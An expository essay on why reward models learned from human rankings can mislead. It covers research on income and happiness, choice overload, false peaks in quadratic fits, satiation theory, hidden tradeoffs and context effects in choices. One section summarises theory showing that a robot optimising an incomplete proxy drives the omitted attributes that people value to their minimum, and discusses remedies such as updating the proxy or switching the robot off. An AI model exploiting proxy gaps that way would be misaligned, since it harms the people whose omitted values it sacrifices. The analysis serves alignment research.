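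Kahneman and Deaton also warned against a cruder argument for satiation. On a graph with income in dollars, well-being always flattens as income rises, and many people take this as proof that money stops mattering. Kahneman and Deaton prefer a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of income covers the same distance. Life evaluation rises steadily on that scale. If the line is straight, going from $50,000 to $100,000 is associated with the same improvement as going from $200,000 to $400,000. Each extra dollar then matters less as income rises, but there is no point at which people have enough.

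In *Experienced well-being rises with income*, Killingsworth (2021) disputed the plateau in daily feelings as well. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across about 1.7 million reports, average happiness rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

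The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) looked separately at happier and less happy people within each income band. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slopes were 1.33 and 1.21, so there was almost no flattening. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below.

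The researchers traced the original plateau in reported happiness to the yes-or-no questions. At high incomes, people gave the positive answer 89% of the time and had no way to report being happier than that, so the questions could measure unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Star ratings can mislead a preference-learning system in the same way. If most answers already get five stars, the ratings will level off even though people still like some answers much better than others. Comparisons between answers avoid this problem because they have no maximum score.

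The joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, without checking whether another threshold fitted better. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, searched for the best-fitting threshold and found it between $175,000 and $250,000. With the threshold at $200,000, happiness was flat above it at every percentile the joint paper had examined.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, let the curve take whatever shape fitted best and found no clear advantage over a straight line. If the curve flattened at all, it was only above $200,000, where the data included few people. Arslan's reading seems safer, because Bennedsen used the same data to choose the break and to measure the slope beyond it, and with so few high earners, a slope that looks flat could easily be rising.

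Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the data compare different people at different incomes without controlling for other differences between them. The least happy 15% at $50,000 are not the same people as the least happy 15% at $200,000, so a flat slope doesn't show that a raise would do nothing for an unhappy person.

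The whole effect of income is also small. In the phone data, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Much of the argument about a plateau is over differences of a point or two.

Two newer studies of life satisfaction reach different conclusions. One of them, *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025), used models that don't assume in advance how life satisfaction changes with income. Life satisfaction stopped rising at an income of about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in the UK, adjusted for household size, but the researchers found no such point in American data. The models combine many decision trees, which predict a constant value above the highest income at which they split the data, so they may show a plateau too readily where there are few high earners.

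Killingsworth has since compared ordinary earners with millionaires and members of the Forbes 400 list of the wealthiest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point life satisfaction scale, and the wealthy groups were close to 6. This comparison is also correlational, and it doesn't measure how the wealthy feel from moment to moment. For income, there is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but the evidence for a ceiling depends on the country, the measure and the statistical model.

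### Too many jams

An experiment published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper suggested that more options aren't always better, even though people can ignore the ones they don't want. They set up a tasting booth in an upmarket grocery store near Stanford University, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. About 60% of shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one, according to a talk by Iyengar quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

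The smaller display sold more jam, even though more shoppers stopped at the larger one. According to the teaching text *Resources*, 3% of the people who stopped bought jam when there were 24 kinds, compared with 30% when there were 6. For every hundred shoppers passing by, the store therefore sold about 2 jars with the larger display and 12 with the smaller. A system that learned from where people stopped would put out more kinds of jam, when learning from sales would have led it to put out fewer.

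The result was dramatic, but two display sizes can't show which number is best, or even whether it lies between them. The researchers also left out the most popular flavours, such as strawberry, to encourage people to try something new, so many shoppers couldn't pick their usual favourite.

Later experiments produced very mixed results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of virtually zero. The effects varied considerably between studies, and larger selections sometimes helped, particularly when people already knew what they liked. The paper found no condition sufficient to produce overload. *Not the jam study again* (Collins, 2014) argued that speakers should either retire the jam story or qualify it heavily.

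*Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), a meta-analysis of 99 observations, found that large selections are more likely to cause overload when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to choose with little effort. Once the analysis accounted for these four factors, the overall effect was significant.

The two meta-analyses can be reconciled if extra options help some people and hinder others, because those effects can cancel out in the average, just as the average drink rating was flat. But Chernev and colleagues drew their four factors from the literature they were trying to explain, so new experiments that deliberately vary those factors would be more convincing. Where overload does occur, the cause is probably the effort of comparing jams, which offsets the benefit of more choice, rather than satiation with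 jam.

### Peaks that come from the fitted curve

Researchers have reported many other cases of "too much of a good thing". Often the evidence is a quadratic, a curve of the form

$$y = c + ax + bx^2,$$

where *x* is the amount of something and *y* is how well it works or how much people like it. If *b* is negative and statistically significant, researchers commonly report an inverted U .

This can create a peak where there is none. Suppose people's liking rises by one point every time an attribute doubles, so that amounts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Returns diminish, but liking never falls. The best-fitting quadratic is about

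$$y = -0.33 + 0.613x - 0.0215x^2.$$

The fitted curve matches all five points to within about 0.26, but it peaks at an amount of 14 and then falls. At an amount of 32, it predicts a score of −2.7, when the true score is 5.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) found in simulations that, under realistic conditions, fitting a quadratic can show a U-shape every time for a relationship like this one. It can also miss a real reversal, even with unlimited data. The paper proposes instead fitting one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values. The result is evidence of a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant. In the example, putting the break between 4 and 8 gives slopes of 0.64 and 0.125, which are both positive, so the false peak disappears.

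The hard part is placing the break. Simonsohn uses a procedure nicknamed Robin Hood, which strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its own side, and forcing them to meet can produce false positives. After the method appeared, Yair Heller found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the break. Simonsohn corrected this with standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

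A later example is a psychology paper proposing that people are most creative when they make moderate use of generative AI at work. In one of its studies, 188 workers rated their own AI use on seven-point scales and their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic fitted to these ratings gave the expected inverted U. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) applied the two-lines test to the same data and found no significant reversal (*p* = 0.81).

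Data from the people who used AI least produced the peak in the fitted curve. About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 for AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply at the low end and then flattened, and a quadratic fitted to that pattern must eventually turn down. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the inverted U disappeared, even though the heavy users who supposedly showed the decline were still in the data.

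A failed two-lines test doesn't prove that more is always better. With so few heavy users, the study could have missed a real decline. Simonsohn found that two reversals reported in published psychology research failed the test, but both U-shapes in a paper by Rogier Kievit passed.

Rolls and colleagues compared ratings before and after a meal, and the sweetness studies grouped people by the pattern of their ratings across concentrations, so the food results don't depend on quadratics.

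A squared term in a reward model can produce a false peak in the same way, so an engineer who sees a peak should check whether people comparing examples beyond it actually preferred the ones with less of the feature.

### Which attributes tend to satiate

The best evidence for satiation concerns things people take in directly. Many people who like mildly sweet drinks find very sweet ones unpleasant, and a second plate of the same food is less appealing than the first. Money is different because people can save it or spend it on whatever they most lack. Extra money matters less the more people have, but it is hard to run out of uses for it. Extra options are in between, since people can ignore them, but only with some effort.

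People are more likely to have an ideal amount of something when they can't easily set the surplus aside, which fits the economists' idea of free disposal. This is only a rule of thumb, drawn from a few cases that are mostly about food, and it doesn't predict what the ideal amount is or how much that amount differs between people.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (2024) found that not everyone wants as much as possible even of happiness. The level people consider ideal differs substantially between societies, so rankings from a place where people want to be as happy as possible would be a poor guide to what people want elsewhere. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

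## Tradeoffs: when more of one good thing costs another

People sometimes turn down more of something they still want because getting it would use up something else they value. This is different from turning down a fourth bowl of soup because they no longer want any. A reader who never tires of detail may still have only an hour to read, and in that case the premise of no offsetting cost is false.

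### A best length for a reader who never tires of detail

Suppose that *q* pages of detail are worth 4√*q* to a reader, and that each page costs the reader one unit of time. The net value of a report is then

$$v(q) = 4\sqrt{q} - q.$$

| Pages | Benefit of detail | Cost in time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2 | 3.66 |
| 3 | 6.93 | 3 | 3.93 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 4 | 4.00 |
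| 9 | 12.00 | 9 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 16.00 | 16 | 0.00 |

A reader who sees reports of one, two and three pages will rank the longest best and the shortest worst. The slope of the net value is 2/√*q* − 1, where *q* is the number of pages. It reaches zero at four pages, so the ideal report is only one page longer than the best example. A nine-page report is only as good as the one-page report, and anything longer is worse than all three examples.

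More detail is always welcome in itself. The sixteenth page still adds about half a unit of benefit, but it takes a whole unit of time.

If many readers with these values compared the three reports, and chose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the straight-line reward that best fit their choices would rise by about 0.46 per page. It would predict that readers prefer a 16-page report to a 3-page one 99.8% of the time, when they would actually prefer it about 2% of the time.

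Unlike the soup eater's limit, this one changes with the time it takes to read a page. If each page takes *c* units of time, the best length is 4/*c*² pages, so a clearer layout that halved *c* from 1 to 1/2 would raise the best length from 4 pages to 16. An engineer who finds that people dislike long reports can either shorten them or make each page quicker to read.

The reader's preferences are even monotone in the economists' sense, because this reader would always take more detail or more free time if the other stayed the same. But a longer report gives the reader more detail and less free time, so monotonicity doesn't determine whether the reader would prefer it to a shorter one.

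### Coombs and Avrunin's theory

In 1977 the psychologist Clyde Coombs and the mathematician George Avrunin proposed a general explanation for peaks like this. Tversky's memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992) quotes Coombs's summary of its two principles: "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". The first requires only diminishing returns, and the second means that each further unit does more harm than the one before. In their example of a holiday, the pleasure levels off as the days go by, while the expense and the trouble of being away from home and work get steadily worse.

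The theory also needs the options to be efficient, meaning that no other option is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest. A hotel that is both more expensive and less pleasant than another is eliminated. Coombs and Avrunin (1988), in *The Structure of Conflict*, describe a similar screening in a dispute between two parties, which leaves an ordered set of the best options. In an efficient set of holidays, a more pleasant one always costs more, because otherwise it would have eliminated the less pleasant one.

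Let *x* be an option's place in this order, *g*(*x*) its good effects and *h*(*x*) its bad effects. The value of the option and the slope of that value are

$$u(x) = g(x) - h(x), \qquad u'(x) = g'(x) - h'(x).$$

As *x* increases, *g*′ falls because good things satiate, and *h*′ rises because bad things escalate. The slope *u*′ can therefore only fall, so it crosses zero at most once, from positive to negative. Value rises to one peak and then declines, unless the peak lies beyond one end of the available options. In the reading example, the bad effects grow by the same amount with each page instead of escalating, but the fading benefit is enough to produce the peak.

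The result gets weaker as the options become more complicated. According to the abstract of the 1977 paper, reproduced in Avrunin's *Publications of George Avrunin*, a single peak is inevitable with one component, quite likely with two, and "must be contrived" with three or more. For example, if job offers are sorted by salary but also differ in how interesting they are and how long the commute is, a person's liking may rise and fall several times along the list, even if every job on it is efficient.

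A single peak is easy to find. *The Structure of Conflict* compares the search to adjusting a shower, where you turn the handle a little and turn it back if the water feels worse. With several peaks, the same procedure can stop at one that isn't the highest. For a system that learns from ranked examples, the theory gives a reason to expect a peak somewhere ahead, but its position depends on the sizes of the benefits and drawbacks, which the theory doesn't supply.

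### When good effects grow or bad effects fade

Swapping the two curves in the reading example turns the peak into a valley. Suppose someone is learning the violin. The benefit grows by one unit per month, but practice is most unpleasant at the beginning, so the total unpleasantness after *q* months is 4√*q* units. The net value is −3 after one month, −3.9 after three and −4 after four. It then rises to zero after 16 months and +5 after 25. Someone who had only made attempts of one, two and three months would rank the shortest best, and a system that continued this trend would recommend giving up.

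The theory also fails when value depends on reaching a threshold. Assembly instructions may be useless until they are complete. If the sixth page completes them and makes them worth 10, and reading each page subtracts 1, then five pages have a net value of −5, six pages 4 and seven pages 3. Net value peaks twice, at zero pages and at six. Anyone comparing only incomplete versions would conclude that shorter instructions were better.

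People may also get used to the bad effects. Coombs and Avrunin allowed for this, as long as people adapt to the bad more slowly than they tire of the good, meaning that the ratio of the slopes, *g*′/*h*′, keeps falling. If readers of long reports learned to skim, so that the burden of reading *q* pages was 2√*q* instead of *q*, the net value would be 2√*q*, which has no peak.

How fast people adapt surely varies. Athletes train themselves to tolerate far more fatigue than most people can. The theory is most convincing where the downsides have an obvious reason to grow, as when each extra hour at work takes time from something more important than the previous hour did.

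### Goods that rise together until they compete

A tradeoff can exist without showing up in the ranked examples. Suppose readers value an answer at the sum of its scores for thoroughness, *t*, and clarity, *c*. Suppose also that the best possible writer could produce any combination where *t*² + *c*² is at most 100. Ordinary writers fall well short of that limit, and those who take more care score higher on both.

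| Answer | Thoroughness | Clarity | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless example | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average example | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Careful example | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| New answer, more thorough | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| New answer, more thorough still | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| New answer, as thorough as possible | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the three examples, thoroughness and clarity always rise together, so a system that rewards thoroughness alone will rank them correctly. At first, its new answers will also be better. It can raise thoroughness from 6 to 8 without any loss, because the careful writer was not at the limit. Beyond 8, each gain in thoroughness is worth less than the clarity it takes away.

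In *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, Walker and Caddigan found that male American college athletes who did better in any one of the ten decathlon events tended to do better in all the others, even though a build that helps with sprinting should be a handicap over long distances.

Walker and Caddigan use a small model to show how differences in training could hide a tradeoff. Suppose a certain type of muscle fibre improves performance in one event and worsens it in another, with standardised effects of 0.5 and −0.5. The fibre contributes the product of these effects, −0.25, to the correlation between the two events. If training improves both events with an effect of 0.7, it contributes 0.49. The measured correlation is then +0.24, although the fibre still helps one event at the expense of the other. The correlation would turn negative only among people who had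 trained equally.

It is less clear whether real decathletes face such conflicts. When Walker and Caddigan adjusted for overall quality, most of the remaining correlations were below 0.1, which suggests that the events are largely independent. But Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, analysed 6,418 decathlon and heptathlon competitions by 1,369 elite athletes and found strong tradeoffs between running, jumping and throwing after controlling for age, experience and wind.

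Choosing only top performers can also make two abilities appear to trade off, as Walker and Caddigan warn. Suppose running and throwing ability are unrelated, each is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and a competition admits only people whose total is at least 5. That leaves only the combinations 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 3 and 3. The correlation among these athletes is −0.5, even though nobody's running interferes with their throwing. Selection may therefore explain part of what Careau and Wilson found. It seems less likely to explain their other result, a tradeoff between throwing and running in how athletes changed with age.

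In preference learning, correlations among the examples are therefore a poor guide to tradeoffs. Qualities that compete can look compatible when the examples include mediocre ones, and unrelated qualities can seem to trade off when only the best examples are collected. A better test is to make one answer more thorough, with the same writer and the same effort, and check how its clarity changes.

### When a reward leaves out something people value

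A learned reward can omit an important attribute because the examples didn't vary in it. If all the compared answers were equally accurate, accuracy cancels out of every score difference in the Bradley–Terry model, and the comparisons provide no evidence that anyone cares about it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps in rewards are a fundamental problem and compares them to the gaps in contracts that lawyers and economists have long studied.

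*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm such an omission can cause. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* strictly increases with each one, so more of any attribute is always better, other things equal. The model represents limited resources as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 on the state of the world *s*, where *C* also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level. A robot maximises a proxy for the person's utility that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

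Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

This might not matter much, if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem therefore concerns how bad things can get. It says that the following two statements are equivalent:

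- For every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every level *u*, every such proxy and every omitted attribute, optimisation eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

The first statement roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction produces a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the utility gained from slightly more of an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. The theorem applies, for example, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows; and if the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero.

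For example, suppose two goods *a* and *b* share a budget, so that *a* + *b* ≤ 0, where zero is today's level of each. Let the person's utility be −*e*<sup>−*a*</sup> − *e*<sup>−*b*</sup>. A robot that cares only about *a* will raise it and lower *b* by the same amount. Utility falls from −2 to about −20 when *a* reaches 3, and to about −148 when *a* reaches 5. Raising *a* can add at most one unit of utility, while the loss from lowering *b* has no limit unless *b* has a minimum.

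If utility were *a* + *b*, the same robot would do no harm, because it would replace each unit of *b* it took with an equally valuable unit of *a*. The set of acceptable states would be unbounded, so the theorem's condition would fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two have reached zero.

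The designer would see early improvements, as the readers did with more thorough answers. Whether the eventual loss is moderate or disastrous depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The theorem describes where optimisation leads if it continues indefinitely, but not how soon utility will start to decline. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy may stop the system earlier, but not necessarily near peak utility.

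### Fixing the others in place, or changing the reward

One remedy in the paper is to stop the robot from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. If the omitted attributes stay constant, and the proxy correctly values the rest given those levels, any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

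The other remedy is for the person to update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot could sacrifice a huge amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before the person had time to react. The safest strategy would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the ones in the proxy.

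With an efficient robot, the person should choose the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. Small enough steps will then increase utility. On the website, revenue and quality each start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being with about 0.07, so the original proxy is a good choice at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and the person should stop the robot.

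When the two remedies are combined, so that the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. The proof also assumes that the utility function is concave and the resource constraint convex, so that extra units tend to add less value and use more resources.

These results are a good reason to revise a reward as conditions change. Doing so is easier than writing down a complete utility function, since someone only has to know which attributes matter most now. But that person must still notice when diversity has become scarce, and community well-being, in particular, is very hard to measure.

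### Exchange rates that change

Giving the system a complete list of the relevant attributes would help, but it isn't enough. With that list, the system could learn how much clarity people would give up for more thoroughness, and stop adding thoroughness when too much clarity would be lost.

If the reward is a weighted sum, *w*<sub>t</sub>*t* + *w*<sub>c</sub>*c*, a unit of thoroughness (*t*) is always worth *w*<sub>t</sub>/*w*<sub>c</sub> units of clarity (*c*). Suppose readers instead value answers at the product *t* × *c*, because a thorough answer is useless if nobody can follow it. A small gain in thoroughness is then worth *c*/*t* times as much as the same gain in clarity. This ratio is 4 for an answer with a thoroughness of 2 and a clarity of 8, and a quarter if the scores are reversed.

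Weighting thoroughness and clarity equally is a good approximation near an answer that scores 5 on both, but farther away, adding them ranks answers poorly. An answer with a thoroughness of 9 and a clarity of 1 gets a total of 10, though readers value it at 9. An answer with scores of 5 and 4 gets a total of 9, though readers value it at 20.

The harm from fixed weights depends on which combinations of thoroughness and clarity are possible. Suppose an answer's value is its thoroughness times its clarity, and the system can divide ten points between them. If it weights thoroughness at 1.01 and clarity at 1, it will put all ten points into thoroughness and produce a worthless answer, when an even split would be worth 25. But if the limit is *t*² + *c*² ≤ 100, the same weights lead to about 7.1 for thoroughness and 7.0 for clarity, which is almost exactly what readers want. The weights produce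 this balance only because each further gain in one quality now requires a larger loss in the other.

What people want can depend on what they already have, as it does with children. Clyde Coombs and the demographer Lolagene Coombs studied how many children people in many countries wanted, and of which sex. Tversky reports that an ideal number of children and an ideal balance between the sexes described people's preferences better than separate ideal numbers of boys and girls did. So how much a couple would like another boy depends partly on how many girls they have.

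Kaliszewski (2024), in *On non-Pareto efficiency*, objects that the usual ways of combining attributes into one number don't explicitly account for balance. The paper proposes functions that do, but they conflict with Pareto efficiency, the principle that an option should win if it is better in one respect and no worse in any other. Violating that principle goes too far for most purposes. An answer that becomes more thorough without losing any clarity is an improvement, even if it is less balanced. The product *t* × *c* favours balance without penalising such gains.

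Even a system with a suitable formula needs examples in which the attributes vary separately. The careless, average and careful answers each scored the same for thoroughness as for clarity, so weights of 1 and 1 fit their ranking as well as weights of 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. These weights imply different exchange rates between the two attributes, and the last pair penalizes clarity. Comparing an answer that is thorough but hard to follow with one that is clear but incomplete would help distinguish between these weights.

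A neural network can learn an exchange rate between thoroughness and clarity that varies across its training data. But if thoroughness rises far beyond that data while clarity stays the same, a ReLU network's score eventually becomes linear. Its exchange rate then stops changing, even though the rate for readers who value thoroughness times clarity (*t* × *c*) continues to fall.

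## Context: when the wanted amount depends on the situation and the comparison

The stability premise is that whatever held when people ranked the examples also holds in new situations. But a sincere and accurate ranking can still be a poor guide to what the same person wants an hour later. By then they may be doing a different task, seeing the same option among different alternatives, or living with an option they had only compared with others.

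### Tasks that reverse what people want

The right amount of detail or brightness depends on the situation. A mechanic who looks up a gearbox in a reference manual wants every part number, torque setting and exception. If the engine catches fire, the same mechanic needs to read "shut off the fuel and get away", and a paragraph on the causes of engine fires would be dangerous. Drivers want a bright dashboard at noon and a dim one at midnight.

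Mixing comparisons from two such situations can produce a preference that is wrong for one of them. Suppose people compare instructions that are brief, medium or full. Each step up in detail adds 1 to the score for people reading a manual and subtracts 1 for people in emergencies. Four fifths of the comparisons come from people reading a manual, but nobody records which ones do. The table shows how often the more detailed instructions win.

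| Difference in detail | Manual readers | People in emergencies | All comparisons together | Best-fitting single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73% | 27% | 64% | 63% |
| Two steps | 88% | 12% | 73% | 74% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score rises by about 0.52 per step. It matches the pooled data to within about one percentage point, so an engineer couldn't tell from the fit that a fifth of the people want the opposite. The model picks the winner in 67% of comparisons, while a model given the situation would pick it in 78%. An engineer could easily attribute the difference to careless judging.

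More data in the same proportions would only confirm the slope of 0.52. If emergencies and other situations were evenly split, the slope would be zero, as it was for the sweetened drinks, and if most were emergencies, it would be negative. The slope therefore depends on who gives feedback, and people in emergencies rarely stop to compare two sets of instructions.

### The compromise effect

People's choices can also depend on what else is on offer. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose between products described by two attributes. The calculators all cost $12, but those with more functions were more likely to need repair. Different groups of students saw different sets of three, and chose as follows:

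| Functions | Chance of repair within two years | Set with 8, 16 and 24 | Set with 16, 24 and 32 | Set with 24, 32 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | – | – |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | – | – | 24% |

When the calculator with 16 functions was the middle option, 48% of students chose it, compared with 26% when it was at one end of the range. Simonson called this the compromise effect. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

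These choices don't fit a single fixed score for each calculator. When the Bradley–Terry rule is extended to three or more options, the ratio between the shares of options *i* and *j* is

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{\,r_i - r_j},$$

whatever else is available. The calculator with 16 functions was about as popular as the one with 24 in the first set, so it should have been about as popular in the second. It was only 58% as popular.

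Students might have different tastes, with each student still having fixed scores. A new option could then draw more buyers from one existing option than from another. Simonson and Tversky tested this in *Choice in Context* (1992) with Minolta cameras, using pictures and descriptions from a shopping catalogue. Of 106 people offered a $170 camera and a $240 camera, half chose each. Another 115 people could also choose a $470 camera. Of these, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

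People who most want an expensive camera with many features would normally prefer the $240 camera to the $170 one. If everyone had fixed scores for the cameras, the added $470 camera should therefore have drawn most of its buyers from the $240 one, which would have lost ground to the $170 one. Instead, the $240 camera's share among people who chose one of the original two rose from 50% to 72%. Simonson and Tversky show that fixed individual scores rule out such a rise under plausible conditions.

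An unavailable option can still change which of the other options people prefer. In Simonson's 1989 study, 57% of students preferred a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% risk of corrosion, to one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the list also included an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When it included an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did.

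People may avoid one extreme much more than the other. In another experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people choosing between a $40 Emerson cassette player and a $150 Sony split almost evenly. Adding a $65 Sony cut the Emerson's share from 51% to 9%, but the $150 Sony's share only from 49% to 43%. The researchers found similar patterns with binoculars and dental insurance, and suggested that people avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price.

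How much people want also depends on the choices they were offered earlier. Simonson and Tversky offered about 100 people gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. Half began with pairs in which an extra coupon cost them $15 in cash, and the other half with pairs in which it cost $5. Both groups then chose between the same gifts, in which an extra coupon cost $10. On average, 53% of the first group took the gift with more coupons, compared with 27% of the second, even though the earlier pairs gave them no information about what a coupon was worth to them.

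Tversky and Simonson's follow-up, *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), replaces the fixed score with a value that has two parts. One part depends on the options a person has seen before, and the other on how an option compares with each of the other options currently available.

The effect makes it harder to find an ideal point. The most popular calculator had 16 functions in the first set (where it led by one percentage point), 24 in the second and 32 in the third. A researcher who tested only one set might conclude that people's ideal was near the middle of its range. So a peak inside the observed range is stronger evidence of an ideal point if it stays in the same place when the range changes.

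The compromise effect requires a middle option, so it can't occur when people compare only two answers, but it can when they rank three or more and engineers then split the ranking into pairs. In the report's first example, the longest answer was 150 words. Adding a 400-word answer would make the 150-word answer the middle option, which might make it more popular without changing how much the reader wants to know.

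### How far the effect carries over to real choices

Some economists think the compromise effect is a sensible response to uncertainty. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains, consumers may not know how many functions they need, but may have a better idea of how their needs compare with other people's. If the products on sale reflect what other people want, someone with average needs can reasonably take the middle one. On this account, the person's needs are stable, and the other options help the person work them out.

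This probably explains some cases, but not all. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment with people who had first looked through five cameras, including all three from the test. These people could not have learned anything new about the market from the third camera, but they showed the same pattern. *Not Just for Consumers* also reports a compromise effect in simple perceptual decisions, where there are no other consumers' tastes to infer.

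A separate dispute is about realism. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) is a critique of research on the related attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Frederick, Lee and Baskin noted that people buying a television look at the pictures on the screens, rather than choosing between a quality score of 7.3 for $390 and one of 8.8 for $610. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect without highly stylised options.

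In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects. Of the 134 tests of the compromise effect, only 17 made at least some participants pay for what they chose, and two took place in real shopping or consumption settings. Two earlier studies that Lang cites found a weaker compromise effect when people spent real money, and another found no clear difference. The effect was also weaker when people could decline to buy anything. Lang nevertheless considers the compromise and attraction effects the best supported of the 15.

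The published numbers therefore probably overstate the compromise effect on shoppers. The larger effect may still apply to preference learning, because people who judge examples for a reward model, like the students, usually have to pick one and don't pay for it or use it. But these studies tested consumer products, so the size of the effect on judgements of chatbot answers is an open question.

### Judging options together or alone

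Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which people see options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see only one. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, found that the two can lead to opposite preferences. In one experiment, students imagined looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller, but those who saw only one would pay an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

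Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When the dictionaries are side by side, people can easily see that one has twice as many entries.

In later experiments, Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found that people seeing one option at a time could even value a smaller amount of the same thing more highly. Students imagined buying ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that it overflowed. The 69 students said they would pay the following amounts:

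| | 8 ounces in a large cup | 7 ounces in a small cup |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one serving | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Students who saw both | $1.85 | $1.56 |

People valued the larger serving at 29 cents more than the smaller one when they judged the two side by side, but at 60 cents less when they judged them separately. In another experiment, 83 students rated a friend's generosity on a scale from 0 to 6. The friend averaged 5.63 for giving a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, but only 5.00 for giving a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500.

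*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), a replication with 403 participants, was mostly successful. It found the preference for less in all three experiments it repeated, according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a summary of a conference talk about the replication. In the gift experiment, the difference grew from 0.70 standard deviations in the original to 0.99 in the replication, but in the ice cream experiment it shrank from 0.74 to 0.32. The replication found weaker support for the unsurprising result that people prefer more when they see both options.

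Side-by-side judgement can be more accurate than judging each option alone. Someone who buys the overflowing cup gets less ice cream, as anyone who saw both cups would know. Comparison helps people notice a difference in amount, but it doesn't show how much that difference will matter to someone who gets only one of the options.

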